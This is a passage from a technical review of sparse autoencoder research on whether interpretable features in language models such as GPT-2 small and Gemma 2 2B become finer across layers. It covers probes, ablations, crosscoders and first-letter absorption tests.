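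When an MLP computes a conjunction, blocking the MLP may weaken the child latent without turning it off. In the earlier example, the MLP changes the state for "murder charge" from (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). A later latent along the second vector normally scores 1.73. With the MLP blocked, it scores 1.15, compared with 0.58 on "electric charge". With a threshold of 1, the latent would still be active on the right inputs, because its encoder can combine the word and the context.

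The main weakness of blocking is that a layer can move a distinction without creating it. Lindsey and colleagues found signs that MLPs pass on many features along new directions. If layer 4 only moves the distinction between legal and electric charges to a new direction, the layer 5 children read the new direction and go silent when the layer is blocked. A probe at layer 4 would reveal that the distinction was there all along, so the two tests are more informative together:

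| Probe at layer 4 | Children when the layer is blocked | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| fails | silent | the layer made a new distinction |
| succeeds | still active on the right inputs | the later dictionary is finer |
| succeeds | silent | the layer strengthened, combined or moved an existing distinction |
| fails | still active on the right inputs | the probe is inadequate |

The last result is possible only if the probe is poor. With the layer blocked, the children's own encoders receive the layer 4 state plus a constant, so they are linear probes of that state that work.

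In the closest existing experiments, Droste and colleagues removed single latents from MLP outputs in Pythia-160M, and the Gemma study removed them from both attention and MLP outputs. Neither study replaced a whole block's output while leaving a known parent in place.

### One dictionary for several layers

Another approach is to train a single SAE on every layer, which avoids comparing separately trained SAEs. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) did this in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, treating each layer's state as a separate training example. The width, starting weights and number of active latents are then the same at every layer. If a parent fires at layer 4 and children fire at layer 5, the cause must be a change in the state.

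Suppose this shared SAE has, in the toy model, one latent for punctuation in general and one for each mark, and only the highest-scoring latent is active. If a comma's state is (4, 3, 0, 0) at both layers, the comma latent scores 5 and the general latent 4.36, so the comma latent is active at both. If the state is instead (4, 1, 1, 1) at layer 4 and (4, 3, 0, 0) at layer 5, the general latent is active at layer 4, where it scores 4.36 against the comma latent's 3.8, and the comma latent is active at layer 5.

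Lawson and colleagues expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on. To test this, they treated each latent's activation on a token as a distribution over layers and compared the distribution's variance for single tokens with its variance over all tokens. For example, a latent that fires only at layer 2 on one token and only at layer 8 on another has a variance of 0 on each token but 9 over both.

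This is roughly what they found in Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Over 10 million tokens, the variance within individual latents made up 54% to 88% of the total variance over layers, so most latents were active at several layers. The variance for a single token was only about 1% to 10% of that latent's variance, so on any one token a latent tends to fire at a single layer, and different latents fire at the next.

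Many of these changes may have nothing to do with refinement. If one latent replaces another and both fire on the same tokens, the feature has probably just changed direction. Lawson and colleagues call this drift a major obstacle. They tried to correct for it with a tuned lens, a learned transformation that makes each layer's state more like the final one. Latents then stayed active over somewhat more layers on a single token, but the overall results were similar. They did not separate one-to-one replacements from cases where several latents replace one.

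A shared dictionary also doesn't show whether a distinction is new or has only grown stronger. If $c$ in the "charge" example rises from 0.25 at layer 4 to 1 at layer 5, the higher-scoring latent changes, although the distinction was already present at layer 4. A general latent along the average layer 4 state scores 1.02 at layer 4, and the legal latent scores 0.88. At layer 5, the general latent scores 1.11 and the legal latent scores 1.41.

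#### Crosscoders and changing directions

A crosscoder allows for drift by giving each latent a separate decoder direction at every layer. Lindsey and colleagues trained one on all layers of an 18-layer model. In a random sample of 50 latents, most had decoder vectors that were longest at one layer and shorter before and after it. The decline was sometimes sudden but often gradual, and many latents had substantial vectors at most or all layers. The directions were much more stable than expected by chance, but they still drifted considerably, even across layers where the vectors stayed long.

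The most useful comparison for a split is between siblings at each layer. If the layer computes the distinction, the comma and full-stop latents can share the vector (4, 1, 1, 1) at layer 4 and have (4, 3, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 3, 0) at layer 5, so their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.64. If the distinction was already present, their similarity is 0.64 at both layers. Vector length would barely distinguish the two cases, since it rises only from 4.36 to 5 in the first.

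The crosscoder might instead learn a general latent that exists only at layer 4 and three specific ones that exist only at layer 5. The sparsity penalty in Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder is

$$\sum_i f_i(x) \sum_\ell \lVert d_i^{\,\ell} \rVert$$

where $d_i^{\,\ell}$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$ at layer $\ell$. In both versions, the penalty on a comma is 4.36 + 5 = 9.36. The version with a separate parent needs four latents instead of three, so a crosscoder that is short of latents should favour the other. A missing parent in a crosscoder is thus no sign that the model lacked a general feature.

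The encoder also creates a difficulty because it sums evidence from all the layers. A latent for legal charges can fire based on layer 5 alone and then help reconstruct layer 4. Lindsey and colleagues also tried a variant in which each latent reads from one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones. If a latent in this variant reads from layer 4 and fires only on legal charges, the distinction must be readable from layer 4. The variant needed three to four times as many latents to match the ordinary crosscoder's performance.

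#### Which layers a crosscoder latent depends on

The finding by Demou and colleagues that the average crosscoder latent depends on only about two of eight layers comes from the formula

$$\text{coherence} = \frac{\sum_\ell S^\ell}{\max_\ell S^\ell}$$

where $S^\ell$ is the average relative change in a latent's activation when the researchers blanked out layer $\ell$. The result is 8 if a latent depends equally on all eight layers and 1 if it depends on only one. In Pythia-410M, the same formula applied to the lengths of the decoder vectors gave more than 7. An ordinary crosscoder latent thus contributes to the reconstruction of nearly every layer but gets its activation from one or two.

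If the latent for a child does not read from layer 4, the distinction may still be present there. The residual stream carries most information forward, so when the same distinction is present at layers 4 and 5, reading either is enough, and the training objective does not reward the crosscoder for reading both.

To encourage latents to use more layers, Demou and colleagues built every latent's weights from a shared set of patterns across layers and hid each layer from the encoder with a probability of 5% during training. The first change alone did not raise coherence, but both together roughly doubled it. In Gemma 2 2B, a latent for US states and cities had a coherence of 6.9, while a latent for digits had 1.0. The number of latents that GPT-4o-mini classified as having a recognisable meaning rose from 405 to 3,319.

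The new crosscoders were also better at text classification. On six tasks using Gemma 2 2B, including classifying topics, languages and product reviews, average F1 scores (out of 100) were 51.2 for the ordinary crosscoder, 64.8 for separate SAEs and 73.0 for the new version. The new version scored 81.9 without hidden layers. These tasks don't test whether a child distinction is readable at an earlier layer.

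Hiding layers introduces its own bias because it penalises latents that depend on a single layer. A distinction that first appears at the last of the eight layers can only be read there, so the training could discourage the latents that would show refinement. Comparing crosscoders trained with and without hidden layers would show how much this affects the result. Demou and colleagues covered only the middle layers. They also trained each version once, so it's unclear how much their latents vary between runs.

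### Whether later layers treat the children differently

Even a distinction that is new at layer 5 may not be used later in the model. Testing this requires examining what later components do with the child features.

The weights give a first answer. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculated how a latent's decoder direction affects the next layer's attention heads. A head compares a query from one token with keys from others to decide where to attend. For a latent with direction $d$, its contributions to the two are

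$$q = \text{norm}(d)\,W_Q, \qquad k = \text{norm}(d)\,W_K$$

where norm is the rescaling that the model applies before attention, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's weights. If two children have the same decoder direction, as in the idealised split, these values are identical, so no head can treat them differently at equal strength. The comma and full-stop latents, with directions (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6, 0), look the same to a head that reads only the first number. A head that reads the second number gets 0.6 from one and 0 from the other.

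Liu and Deng used these weights to find latents with an unusually focused role in attention in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and then removed them. For latents that shaped queries, the median effect on attention was 43 to 2,161 times as large as for latents of similar size on the same prompt. For latents that shaped keys, it was 9 to 37 times as large. The weights therefore predict real effects, but the calculation covers only where the next layer attends. Two children with identical queries and keys could still differ in what the heads copy, in the MLP, or several layers later. The main experiments do not compare parents with their children.

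Training can also take the model's output into account. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, put an SAE's reconstruction into GPT-2 small in place of the real state. They trained the SAE to keep the model's predictions the same, with a penalty on the activations. Because the SAE could preserve predictions by sending later layers down an unusual path, they also trained a version that had to reproduce the states at later layers. At layer 6, three SAEs with similar effects on the model's prediction loss compared as follows:

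| What the SAE preserves | L0 | Latents in use | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The model's predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later states | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "issued by" and "posted by". The SAE that preserved predictions and later states had latents that fired on "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. In the region of the dictionary that Braun and colleagues examined, it had 20 latents for "by" and 11 for "at", compared with 31 and 19 in the ordinary SAE. The ordinary SAE's latents also had closer neighbours on average, which is a rough sign of more splitting.

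Some of what the ordinary SAE captured had almost no effect on the model's predictions. At layer 10, it had a cluster of 593 latents that pointed away from the direction in which the states varied most. The other SAE had two such latents. When Braun and colleagues replaced the component along that direction with values from other texts, at every token except the first, the model's predictions barely changed.

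Yet the new objective did not reduce splitting everywhere. The SAE trained on predictions and later states had 48 latents for tokens that mark the start of a new text, compared with 2 in the ordinary SAE. The new objective still includes a sparsity penalty, so it can lose parent features. SAEs trained only on predictions also learned quite different latents when the random seed changed, although the version with later states was much more consistent.

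All these comparisons were made within single layers. To test a split between layers, one would train such SAEs at both layers. If the children disappear from the layer 5 dictionary, they probably described variation that has little effect on the output. If they remain at layer 5 but are absent at layer 4, that would favour refinement, though the grid's problem with faint distinctions would still apply.

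Attribution graphs trace the effects of latents on a specific prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced a model's MLPs with a sparse dictionary whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. The strength of an arrow from latent $s$ to latent $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the direct paths between them. If two children have similar weights $w$ to the same later latents, the model treats them alike on that prompt.

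Researchers group similar latents by hand and draw each group as one box. For example, in a graph of how a model completes the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", separate boxes for the words lead to boxes for their first letters. Grouping makes the graph readable, and it is reasonable when split latents have the same role. But grouping them means deciding that their differences don't matter, so researchers need to compare the split latents first.

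Children that divide up contexts are also rarely active together. A graph for "murder charge" may contain only the legal latent and one for "electric charge" only the electrical latent, so one has to compare graphs for matched prompts. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so it misses any effect a child has on where later heads attend. Liu and Deng's calculation captures some of these effects.

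### Which tests researchers have run on splits between layers

| Test | Closest existing experiment | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of layers and widths | SAEs at every layer of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, compared at one width each | a wider SAE at the parent's layer |
| Probe for the children | text classification by Demou and colleagues | labels based on the children of a split |
| Removing the parent | ablations by Balcells and colleagues and the Gemma deactivation study | a selection of known splits |
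| Blocking the layer | removal of single latents from attention and MLP outputs | whole blocks, with the parent left in place |
| Shared dictionary | Lawson and colleagues, Lindsey and colleagues | a count of how often several latents replace one |
| Later use of the children | Braun and colleagues, Liu and Deng, Ameisen and colleagues | a comparison of children across layers |

Of these experiments, ablation is the most similar to a test that researchers have already applied to latents in different layers, but its result is the least useful for separating the two explanations. The probe and the blocking test would require little computing power, since they need only the model, two existing SAEs and enough texts in which the parent fires. One could start with the specialising latents for "evidence" and "special" that Balcells and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

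## Word-sense and physics features that seem to become finer with depth

In three published chains of latents, features seem to become finer from layer to layer. Two of the chains follow a single word through GPT-2 small, and the third follows particle physics through Gemma 2 2B. Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these chains reflects refinement across layers or a finer dictionary.

### "Evidence" in GPT-2 small

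In the SAE for the state entering layer 2, latent 24349 fires on "evidence" in court cases, in discussions of what causes economic phenomena, and in connection with scientific data. At layer 4, latent 8314 fires mainly on evidence in court. Balcells and colleagues found both in one family of latents, whose members in later layers fire on the word in mutually exclusive contexts.

The model may have sorted evidence into kinds, but sparsity alone favours latents that fire only on combinations such as "evidence" in a legal text, regardless of how the model represents the contexts.

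The search method in *Analyzing how SAE features evolve across a forward pass* also favoured narrowing, because even a very narrow child has high necessity. Balcells and colleagues found the "evidence" and "special" families by necessity, and a third family by Jaccard similarity. The third family starts with latent 22156 at layer 6, and all its later members fire on the idea of an important moment. It doesn't narrow, as expected, since Jaccard similarity penalises narrowing.

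Belonging to the same family is weak evidence that one feature descends from another. For example, another family, based on Pearson correlation, covers both the names "Allen" and "Adams".

The study also compared only neighbouring layers, and high necessity between each pair of neighbours does not guarantee high necessity across two layers. Suppose a layer 3 latent fires on 1,000 tokens, a layer 2 latent fires on 900 of them, and a layer 4 latent fires only on 100 of those 1,000. The two necessities are 0.9 and 1, yet the layer 4 latent's 100 tokens could be exactly the ones on which the layer 2 latent does not fire. This is unlikely for "evidence", since the early latent does fire in court cases, but a direct count between layers 2 and 4 would show whether it happens.

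#### Did layers 2 and 3 add the context?

If the model refined the feature, attention in layers 2 and 3 brought in context from earlier words such as "jury" or "trial". GPT-2 small does separate some meanings at about this depth. In SAEs at the fourth layer, Minegishi and colleagues found that the strongest latent for "space" promoted words like "flight" and "gravity" in a sentence about astronauts. In a sentence about a gap between teeth, the strongest latent promoted "Layout" and "occupied". This result doesn't show when the context arrived, because two attention blocks have already run by the time the state enters layer 2, and either could have supplied it.

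The two dictionaries also differ more than their equal width suggests. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, which introduced the SAEs that Balcells and colleagues used, reports that each SAE has 24,576 latents, some of which never fire.

| State entering layer | L0 | Latents that fire at all | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.8 | 80.0% | 98.1% |
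| 4 | 33.1 | 97.7% | 95.8% |
| 5 | 43.6 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| 7 | 57.3 | 100% | 93.1% |

The SAE at layer 4 has about 4,350 more working latents than the one at layer 2 and activates 76% more latents per token. It therefore has more room for a separate court latent, whether or not the model's representation changed between the two layers.

One likely reason for the rise in L0 is that all the SAEs had the same sparsity coefficient, as *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* explains. Residual stream vectors get longer with depth. Squared error grows with the square of their length, but the L1 penalty grows only in proportion to it, so the penalty has less influence on training in later layers.

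This can produce a new latent without any new distinction. Suppose part of the state has length $c$ along a direction of its own, and a latent for that direction would fire at $f$. Its contribution to the loss is

$$(c - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

which is lowest at $f = c - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $c$ is less than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $c = 0.4$, the latent stays silent. If the whole state doubles in length, $c$ becomes 0.8 and the latent fires at 0.3. The model rescales the state before each block reads it, so the doubling makes no difference to the model.

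The similarity between siblings roughly indicates how large the distinction is. Within each layer of the "evidence" family, the decoder directions had cosine similarities of at least 0.75. In the earlier example of two meanings with states (1, $c$, 0) and (1, 0, $c$), the similarity is $1/(1+c^2)$, so 0.75 corresponds to a $c$ of about 0.58. If the directions reflect the states, the context-specific part is at most 0.58 times as long as the part for the word itself. A second latent would then reduce the squared error by at most 0.17, less than the 0.30 that the narrow SAE in that example could remove by using the latent elsewhere. A distinction this small could easily be present at layer 2 without getting its own latent.

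#### A test for the court latent

A linear probe could show whether the distinction was already present in earlier layers. One would collect texts in which latent 24349 fires on "evidence" at layer 2, label each occurrence by whether latent 8314 fires on it at layer 4, and train a probe to predict the label from the state entering each of layers 0 to 4. Accuracy at layer 0 is a natural baseline.

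High accuracy at layer 2 would mean that the court context arrived earlier, while a later jump would suggest that layers 2 and 3 added it. In either case, blocking what those layers add would show whether latent 8314 depends on it. Balcells and colleagues report no separate ablation result for this pair.

The available figures make a purely new distinction the less likely reading.

### "Special" in GPT-2 small

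Latent 16673 at layer 5 fires on "special" in several contexts. At layer 7, latent 5871 fires mainly on "Special" in the titles of law-enforcement officials, as in "Special Agent". This chain also comes from the necessity search.

A shortage of working latents is a much weaker explanation here, because 99.7% of the latents at layer 5 already fire, although L0 still rises by 31% between the two layers. The layer depth also fits refinement better than it does for "evidence", since Minegishi and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's latents separate word meanings more clearly from about layer 6. However, they varied depth at only one width and width only at layer 4, so their results don't show whether a wider dictionary at layer 5 would have separated the meanings just as well.

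Part of the distinction can be made without context, because GPT-2's tokeniser has different tokens for "special" and "Special", so the embedding already encodes the capital letter. A probe that compared job titles with all other uses could score well by detecting capitals. A fair test would use only capitalised examples, such as "Special Agent" and "Special Olympics".

Even then, the model has no access to "Agent" or "Olympics" when it processes "Special", so it has to rely on clues earlier in the sentence, such as "FBI". Latent 5871 might represent a prediction that "Agent" comes next rather than a narrower meaning of "special". To find out, one could remove the latent and measure how much the probability of "Agent" falls. A large drop would mean the model had computed something useful, but the latent would be better described as preparing an output than as a subdivision of latent 16673.

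#### Splitting in one model and merging in another

Lindsey and colleagues found an apparently opposite pattern in another model, where latents for "special", "particular" and "exceptional" feed a general latent for uniqueness in an MLP's output. The two findings are compatible because they involve different groupings. The early GPT-2 latent covers "special" in many contexts, and the later one covers it in a single context. The uniqueness latent covers some uses of several words.

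The latents that feed into the uniqueness latent are specific to certain contexts, so they resemble latent 5871 more than latent 16673. A model could first separate uses of "special" by context and then combine those that mean "unique" with similar uses of other words. It would make sense for this combination to exclude "Special Agent", which has little to do with being unique.

The contrast shows that a word's latents need not keep getting narrower with depth. But because each team used a method suited to finding the pattern it found, we can't conclude that GPT-2 small splits "special" while the other model merges it. Comparing the models would require applying both methods to each.

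### Particle physics in Gemma 2 2B

The longest of the three chains ends at latent 14548, in the SAE for the state after layer 24. Its description mentions particle physics and the parameters of the Standard Model, the main theory of elementary particles. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* traces this latent back by applying its nearest-predecessor rule at each layer. A language model wrote the chain's descriptions, which are shortened here.

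| After layer | Latent | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14403 | neglect or care in families |
| 2 | 12939 | numbers from surveys and observations |
| 4 | 11935 | particle physics and interactions |
| 5 | 14558 | mathematical notation or scientific data |
| 6 | 2452 | detection of dark matter |
| 7 | 16335 | particle physics measurements |
| 11 | 7614 | particle physics, especially W and Z bosons |
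| 13 | 4955 | particle physics experiments |
| 17 | 8130 | gauge bosons, the particles that carry forces |
| 21 | 14511 | fundamental physics |
| 24 | 14548 | particle physics and the Standard Model |

The researchers suggest that the MLP at layer 7 added a theme of datasets and measurements to the existing physics content, and that the MLP at layer 17 added gauge theory, the mathematical framework behind the Standard Model. They describe the chain after layer 17 as less about measurements and more about theory.

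The physics latents change subject with depth more than they steadily narrow. The latent for W and Z bosons after layer 11 has a more specific description than the latent for experiments after layer 13, and "gauge bosons" after layer 17 is narrower than "fundamental physics" after layer 21.

#### The two weak links

The directions change most at the turning points. A latent's closest match may come from the previous residual stream or from the MLP's output:

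| Latent | Similarity to closest earlier residual latent | Similarity to closest MLP latent |
|---|---|---|
| 16335, after layer 7 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| 8130, after layer 17 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

A similarity of 0.30 is well above the roughly 0.08 expected for the best match among 16,384 random directions in a state this size. But two latents with that similarity share only 9% of their squared length, and two with a similarity of 0.48 share 23%. The two angles add up to about 134 degrees, so the latent after layer 17 could be at a right angle to the one after layer 6 even if nothing had changed between layers 7 and 16.

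In a separate steering experiment, the same researchers cut their chains wherever the similarity to the earlier residual latent fell below 0.5. That rule would divide the physics chain into at least three pieces. They classify both latents as "processed", meaning that the MLP modified an existing feature. Under their scheme, a low residual score with a high MLP score suggests a new feature instead, but they set the cut-offs separately for each layer and don't give them for this chain.

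The high MLP scores are consistent with a new distinction, but an MLP that only moved an existing feature to a new direction could produce the same scores.

The dictionary could also have caused the weak link at layer 7. The chain has a particle physics latent after layer 4, then moves to mathematical notation and dark matter before returning to particle physics. The SAE after layer 6 may have lacked a latent for particle physics measurements, leaving dark matter as the closest match. The *Gemma Scope* collection has an SAE with about 65,000 latents at the same layer. If that SAE has a latent that points in nearly the same direction as latent 16335 and fires on the same tokens, the 16,384-latent SAE probably caused the weak link. If it doesn't, the next step would be to block the layer 7 MLP on physics texts and see whether latent 16335 still fires.

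#### Why one chain cannot show a split

A split needs at least two successors, but this method selects exactly one predecessor for each latent. Starting from one latent after layer 24, it gives one residual latent per layer, so the chain would look the same whether latent 2452 had one successor or ten.

Tracing other physics latents back to see where their chains meet could reveal a split. The study lists several candidates, including latents for electromagnetic interactions after layer 24, quantum theory after layer 21 and dark matter after layer 18. If the dark matter and particle physics chains both led to latent 2452, they would share a predecessor, but one would still have to check that their latents divide up the texts on which latent 2452 fires. One could also search forwards from latent 2452. If its closest match after layer 7 is another dark matter latent, that latent is its more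 natural successor.

A chain can also connect subjects that aren't related as general and specific. The study traced a latent for London after layer 12 back to predecessors about fashion in the first half of the model. This link may be meaningful, because other researchers had found that steering strongly with the London latent made the model write about fashion and exhibitions. The study concludes that the latent retains some of its predecessors' content.

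They also tested physics latents by steering. They prompted Gemma with the start of a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics, suppressed ten physics latents together with related latents from their chains, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Suppressing latents across several layers removed the subject more effectively than suppressing only the original ten. The chains therefore contain latents that influence whether the model writes about physics, but any good collection of physics latents would have this effect, so the result doesn't show that one latent developed from another. A separate experiment removed individual predecessors, but it covered layers 6, 12 and 18 and so did not test the links at layers 7 and 17.

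### Where layers and widths meet in GPT-2 small

Two sets of existing SAEs allow a partial comparison of depth and width. One covers every layer of GPT-2 small at 24,576 latents, and the other covers eight widths at layer 8. The table gives the L0 of each SAE near layer 8 and 24,576 latents, where the two sets overlap.

| Latents | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,288 | none | 43.9 | none |
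| 24,576 | 57.3 | 65.5 and 42.9 | 71.1 |
| 49,152 | none | 42.4 | none |
| 98,304 | none | 43.9 | none |

Layer 8 has two SAEs with 24,576 latents, one from the width series and one from the layer series. *Feature Splitting SAEs*, by the developer jbloom, describes the training method for the two series as identical. The settings published in jbloom's *GPT2 Small SAEs* and the training log *Jbloom's workspace* match on the sparsity coefficient, the learning rate and the 300 million training tokens. But the two dictionaries are different. On the website Neuronpedia, latent 308 in the width series has a description about comparing sizes, while latent 308 in the layer series has one description about research and another about words containing "ear".

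This pair could provide the missing baseline for the turnover that Balcells and colleagues measured between layers. If more than half of the latents in this pair also lack a match at the same 0.95 threshold, differences between dictionaries could account for much of that turnover.

However, a high match rate would be more informative than a low one. Despite the matching settings, L0 is 53% higher in one SAE than in the other, while it rises by only 14% from layer 7 to layer 8 and by 9% from layer 8 to layer 9. That unusually large difference in sparsity could explain many unmatched latents. If nearly all the latents matched despite it, that would be strong evidence that the turnover between layers comes from the model.

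One could also use the width series to test splits between layers 8 and 9, by looking for the layer 9 children in the two wider SAEs at layer 8. Failing to find them would be less informative than finding them, because the wider SAEs allow far fewer active latents per token than the layer 9 SAE does.

For "special", the narrower SAEs are more useful. Latent 5871 at layer 7 may have a counterpart at layer 8, which one could trace through progressively narrower SAEs until a general "special" latent replaces it. If that general latent fires on the same tokens as latent 16673 at layer 5, then narrowing the dictionary at one layer has the same effect as going back to an earlier layer. A difference between dictionaries would then be enough to produce the published pattern, though the model might still have contributed to it.

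Any of these comparisons would need many separate documents, since a word like "evidence" often occurs repeatedly in the same one. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore calculate uncertainty by resampling documents instead of tokens. Suppose 30% of 300 occurrences are about courts. The standard error would be about 2.6 percentage points if the occurrences were independent, but about 10 points if they came from 20 equally long documents, each about a single subject.

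Neither set includes a wider SAE at layer 2 or layer 5, where the two word chains begin. Training the layer 8 SAE with 98,304 latents took about seven hours, so on similar hardware one could train both missing SAEs in less than a day.

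## First-letter features in Gemma 2 across layers and widths

A token's spelling determines whether a latent for "begins with L" should fire. The latents in the chains for "evidence", "special" and particle physics have no such independent standard. Chanin and colleagues used spelling to measure splitting and absorption in residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, which Lieberum and colleagues released for every layer of Gemma 2 2B.

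### The task and the reference probe

The test covers single tokens made of English letters, with or without a leading space. Each prompt gives the model a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word without its answer. The researchers read the model's state at the new word, not at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer.

At each layer, they trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and tested it on the rest. The probe for L gives a direction for "starts with L" and shows whether the state contains that information. If the probe correctly identifies a word as starting with L but the SAE's "L" latent does not activate, the latent has missed information that was present in the state.

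For each letter, they then found the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's and scored it by F1,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where the precision $P$ is the share of the latent's tokens that really begin with the letter, and the recall $R$ is the share of the letter's tokens on which the latent fires.

No SAE matched the probe. Latents in SAEs with a low L0 had high precision but missed many words, while those in SAEs with a high L0 caught more words but were less precise. Average F1 was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25. An L0 of 40 is therefore about right for this task in the first half of the model and too low in the second half. The best L0 also depends on the letter, and rare letters such as "z" did best at the lowest L0.

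### Counting the latents for one letter

To count the latents that share a letter, Chanin and colleagues used a $k$-sparse probe, a linear probe limited to $k$ latents. They first trained a probe on all the latents with a penalty on its weights, then kept the $k$ latents with the largest weights and trained an ordinary probe on those. They raised $k$ one step at a time, up to 15, and counted a split whenever the extra latent improved F1 by more than 0.03, because that latent was detecting words that the others missed.

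The clearest example comes from the 16,000-latent SAE at layer 0, which describes the state after the model's first layer and has an L0 of 105. For "L", adding a second latent to the probe raises F1 by about 0.08, and each later addition raises it by less than 0.01. Latent 7112 fires on tokens with a small "l" and latent 7657 on tokens with a capital "L". For "N", each added latent raises F1 by less than 0.01. The choice of 0.03 as the threshold matters little here, and Chanin and colleagues write that any value between 0.01 and 0.05 detects splits well.

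The model has to keep "n" and "N" apart just as it does "l" and "L", so the case distinction alone can't explain why "L" split and "N" didn't. The states for "l" and "L" may lie further apart than those for "n" and "N", or the dictionary may have divided one letter and not the other without any such difference. Splits by case may be common at this depth. *From Input to Output* (2026), which inspected latents at five layers, reports that those at layer 0 often capture capitalisation and parts of words, while those at layer 6 more often capture associations between words.

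A curve can be flat, like the one for "N", even if a single latent misses some of the letter's words. Suppose two latents never fire on the wrong letter and together cover all the letter's words, with the second covering a share $s$ that the first misses. Adding the second latent then improves F1 by $s/(2-s)$, which exceeds 0.03 only if $s$ is more than about 5.8%.

| Words covered by the second latent | F1 with one latent | Improvement | Counts as a split |
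|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.980 | 0.020 | no |
| 6% | 0.969 | 0.031 | yes |
| 30% | 0.824 | 0.176 | yes |

If ten latents each absorbed 1% of the "N" words, the curve would stay almost flat. The absorption measure is meant to catch such cases.

### Detecting absorption

Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens that the linear probe classified correctly but on which all the latents counted for that letter were silent. For up to 200 of these tokens per letter, they estimated how much each active latent contributed to the model's answer, measured as

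$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \ne y} g_l$$

where $g_y$ is the model's score for the correct letter and the sum runs over the 25 wrong ones. Removing every latent in turn would be slow, so they approximated the effect from the gradient of $m$.

A token counts as absorbed if removing one latent lowers $m$ by at least 1.0 more than removing any other, and that latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

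The earlier example of "short", from an SAE at layer 3 with an L0 of 59, meets these conditions. The main "S" latent, number 6510, has an F1 of 0.81 overall but does not fire on this word, where latent 1085 fires instead. Removing latent 1085 lowers $m$ by more than 6, while removing any other latent changes it by less than 0.5. Its similarity to the probe is only 0.12, but that is nearly five times the minimum. Latent 1085 fires only on variants of one word, so it would hardly improve the F1 of a probe for "S" and does not count as a split.

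This measure is deliberately conservative. It misses cases where several latents share the absorbed role or where the main latent still fires weakly. Chanin and colleagues saw this weak firing in a simulation where the general feature varied in strength. When the specific feature was present, the general latent's activation typically fell from 1.00 to 0.22.

The measure also stops working after layer 17. By then, attention has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so removing a latent at the word itself no longer changes the answer.

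Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, replaced the removal step with a calculation that works at every layer. Each active latent contributes its activation times the component of its decoder direction along the probe. If $M$ is the total contribution of the letter's main latents and $A$ that of the absorbing latents, a token with absorption gets the score

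$$\frac{A}{A+M}$$

A token's score is 1 if the main latents are inactive and 0.75 if they contribute 1 and the others contribute 3. A token without absorption gets 0. The final score is the average over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

The new version detects partial absorption, but it no longer shows that the model uses the absorbing latent. Under the default settings, any other latent can count as absorbing if it makes a positive contribution, however small, so the new figures aren't comparable with the original rates.

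Absorption doesn't always cause poor recall. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports that in ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9% to 70% of a letter's words, but no other latent had absorbed the rest. Recall was low because those SAEs had no proper latent for the letter.

### How the results vary with width, L0 and layer

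Chanin and colleagues found more splits per letter at lower L0, and more absorption both at lower L0 and in wider SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues extended the comparison to SAEs with up to a million latents at layers 5, 12 and 19, and found that absorption kept increasing with width. These comparisons hold the layer fixed, so the model can't have caused the differences.

Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for a word's true first letter and switching on the one for a random letter. At the best layers, 7 to 9, this could substantially shift the answer to the new letter, but it worked better with 16,000 latents than with 65,000. This is expected if a wider dictionary spreads a letter over more latents, because the experiment changes only one latent for each letter.

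The type of dictionary also matters. *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) trained a different kind of sparse dictionary with 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B and found an absorption score of only 0.017 and about one latent per letter. Greater width does not always make things worse either, since Peng and colleagues saw the general "a" latent return in their widest SAE.

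The evidence on depth is harder to interpret. Chanin and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in absorption across layers 0 to 17. But each layer had many SAEs with different L0s, so an average could hide large differences between individual SAEs at neighbouring layers.

Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) found such differences in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*. They studied how deleting some of a model's weights affects SAEs, and for comparison they ran the SAEBench tests on the intact Gemma 2 2B with one SAE per layer. The table groups their results for the intact model. Full absorption is a stricter measure for cases where the main latents do not activate.

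| Layers | Absorption score | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.013 | 0.032 |
| 1–4 | 0.090–0.133 | 0.022–0.091 |
| 5–8 | 0.035–0.044 | 0.013–0.026 |
| 9–13 | 0.056–0.134 | 0.050–0.125 |
| 14–17 | 0.031–0.038 | 0.025–0.041 |
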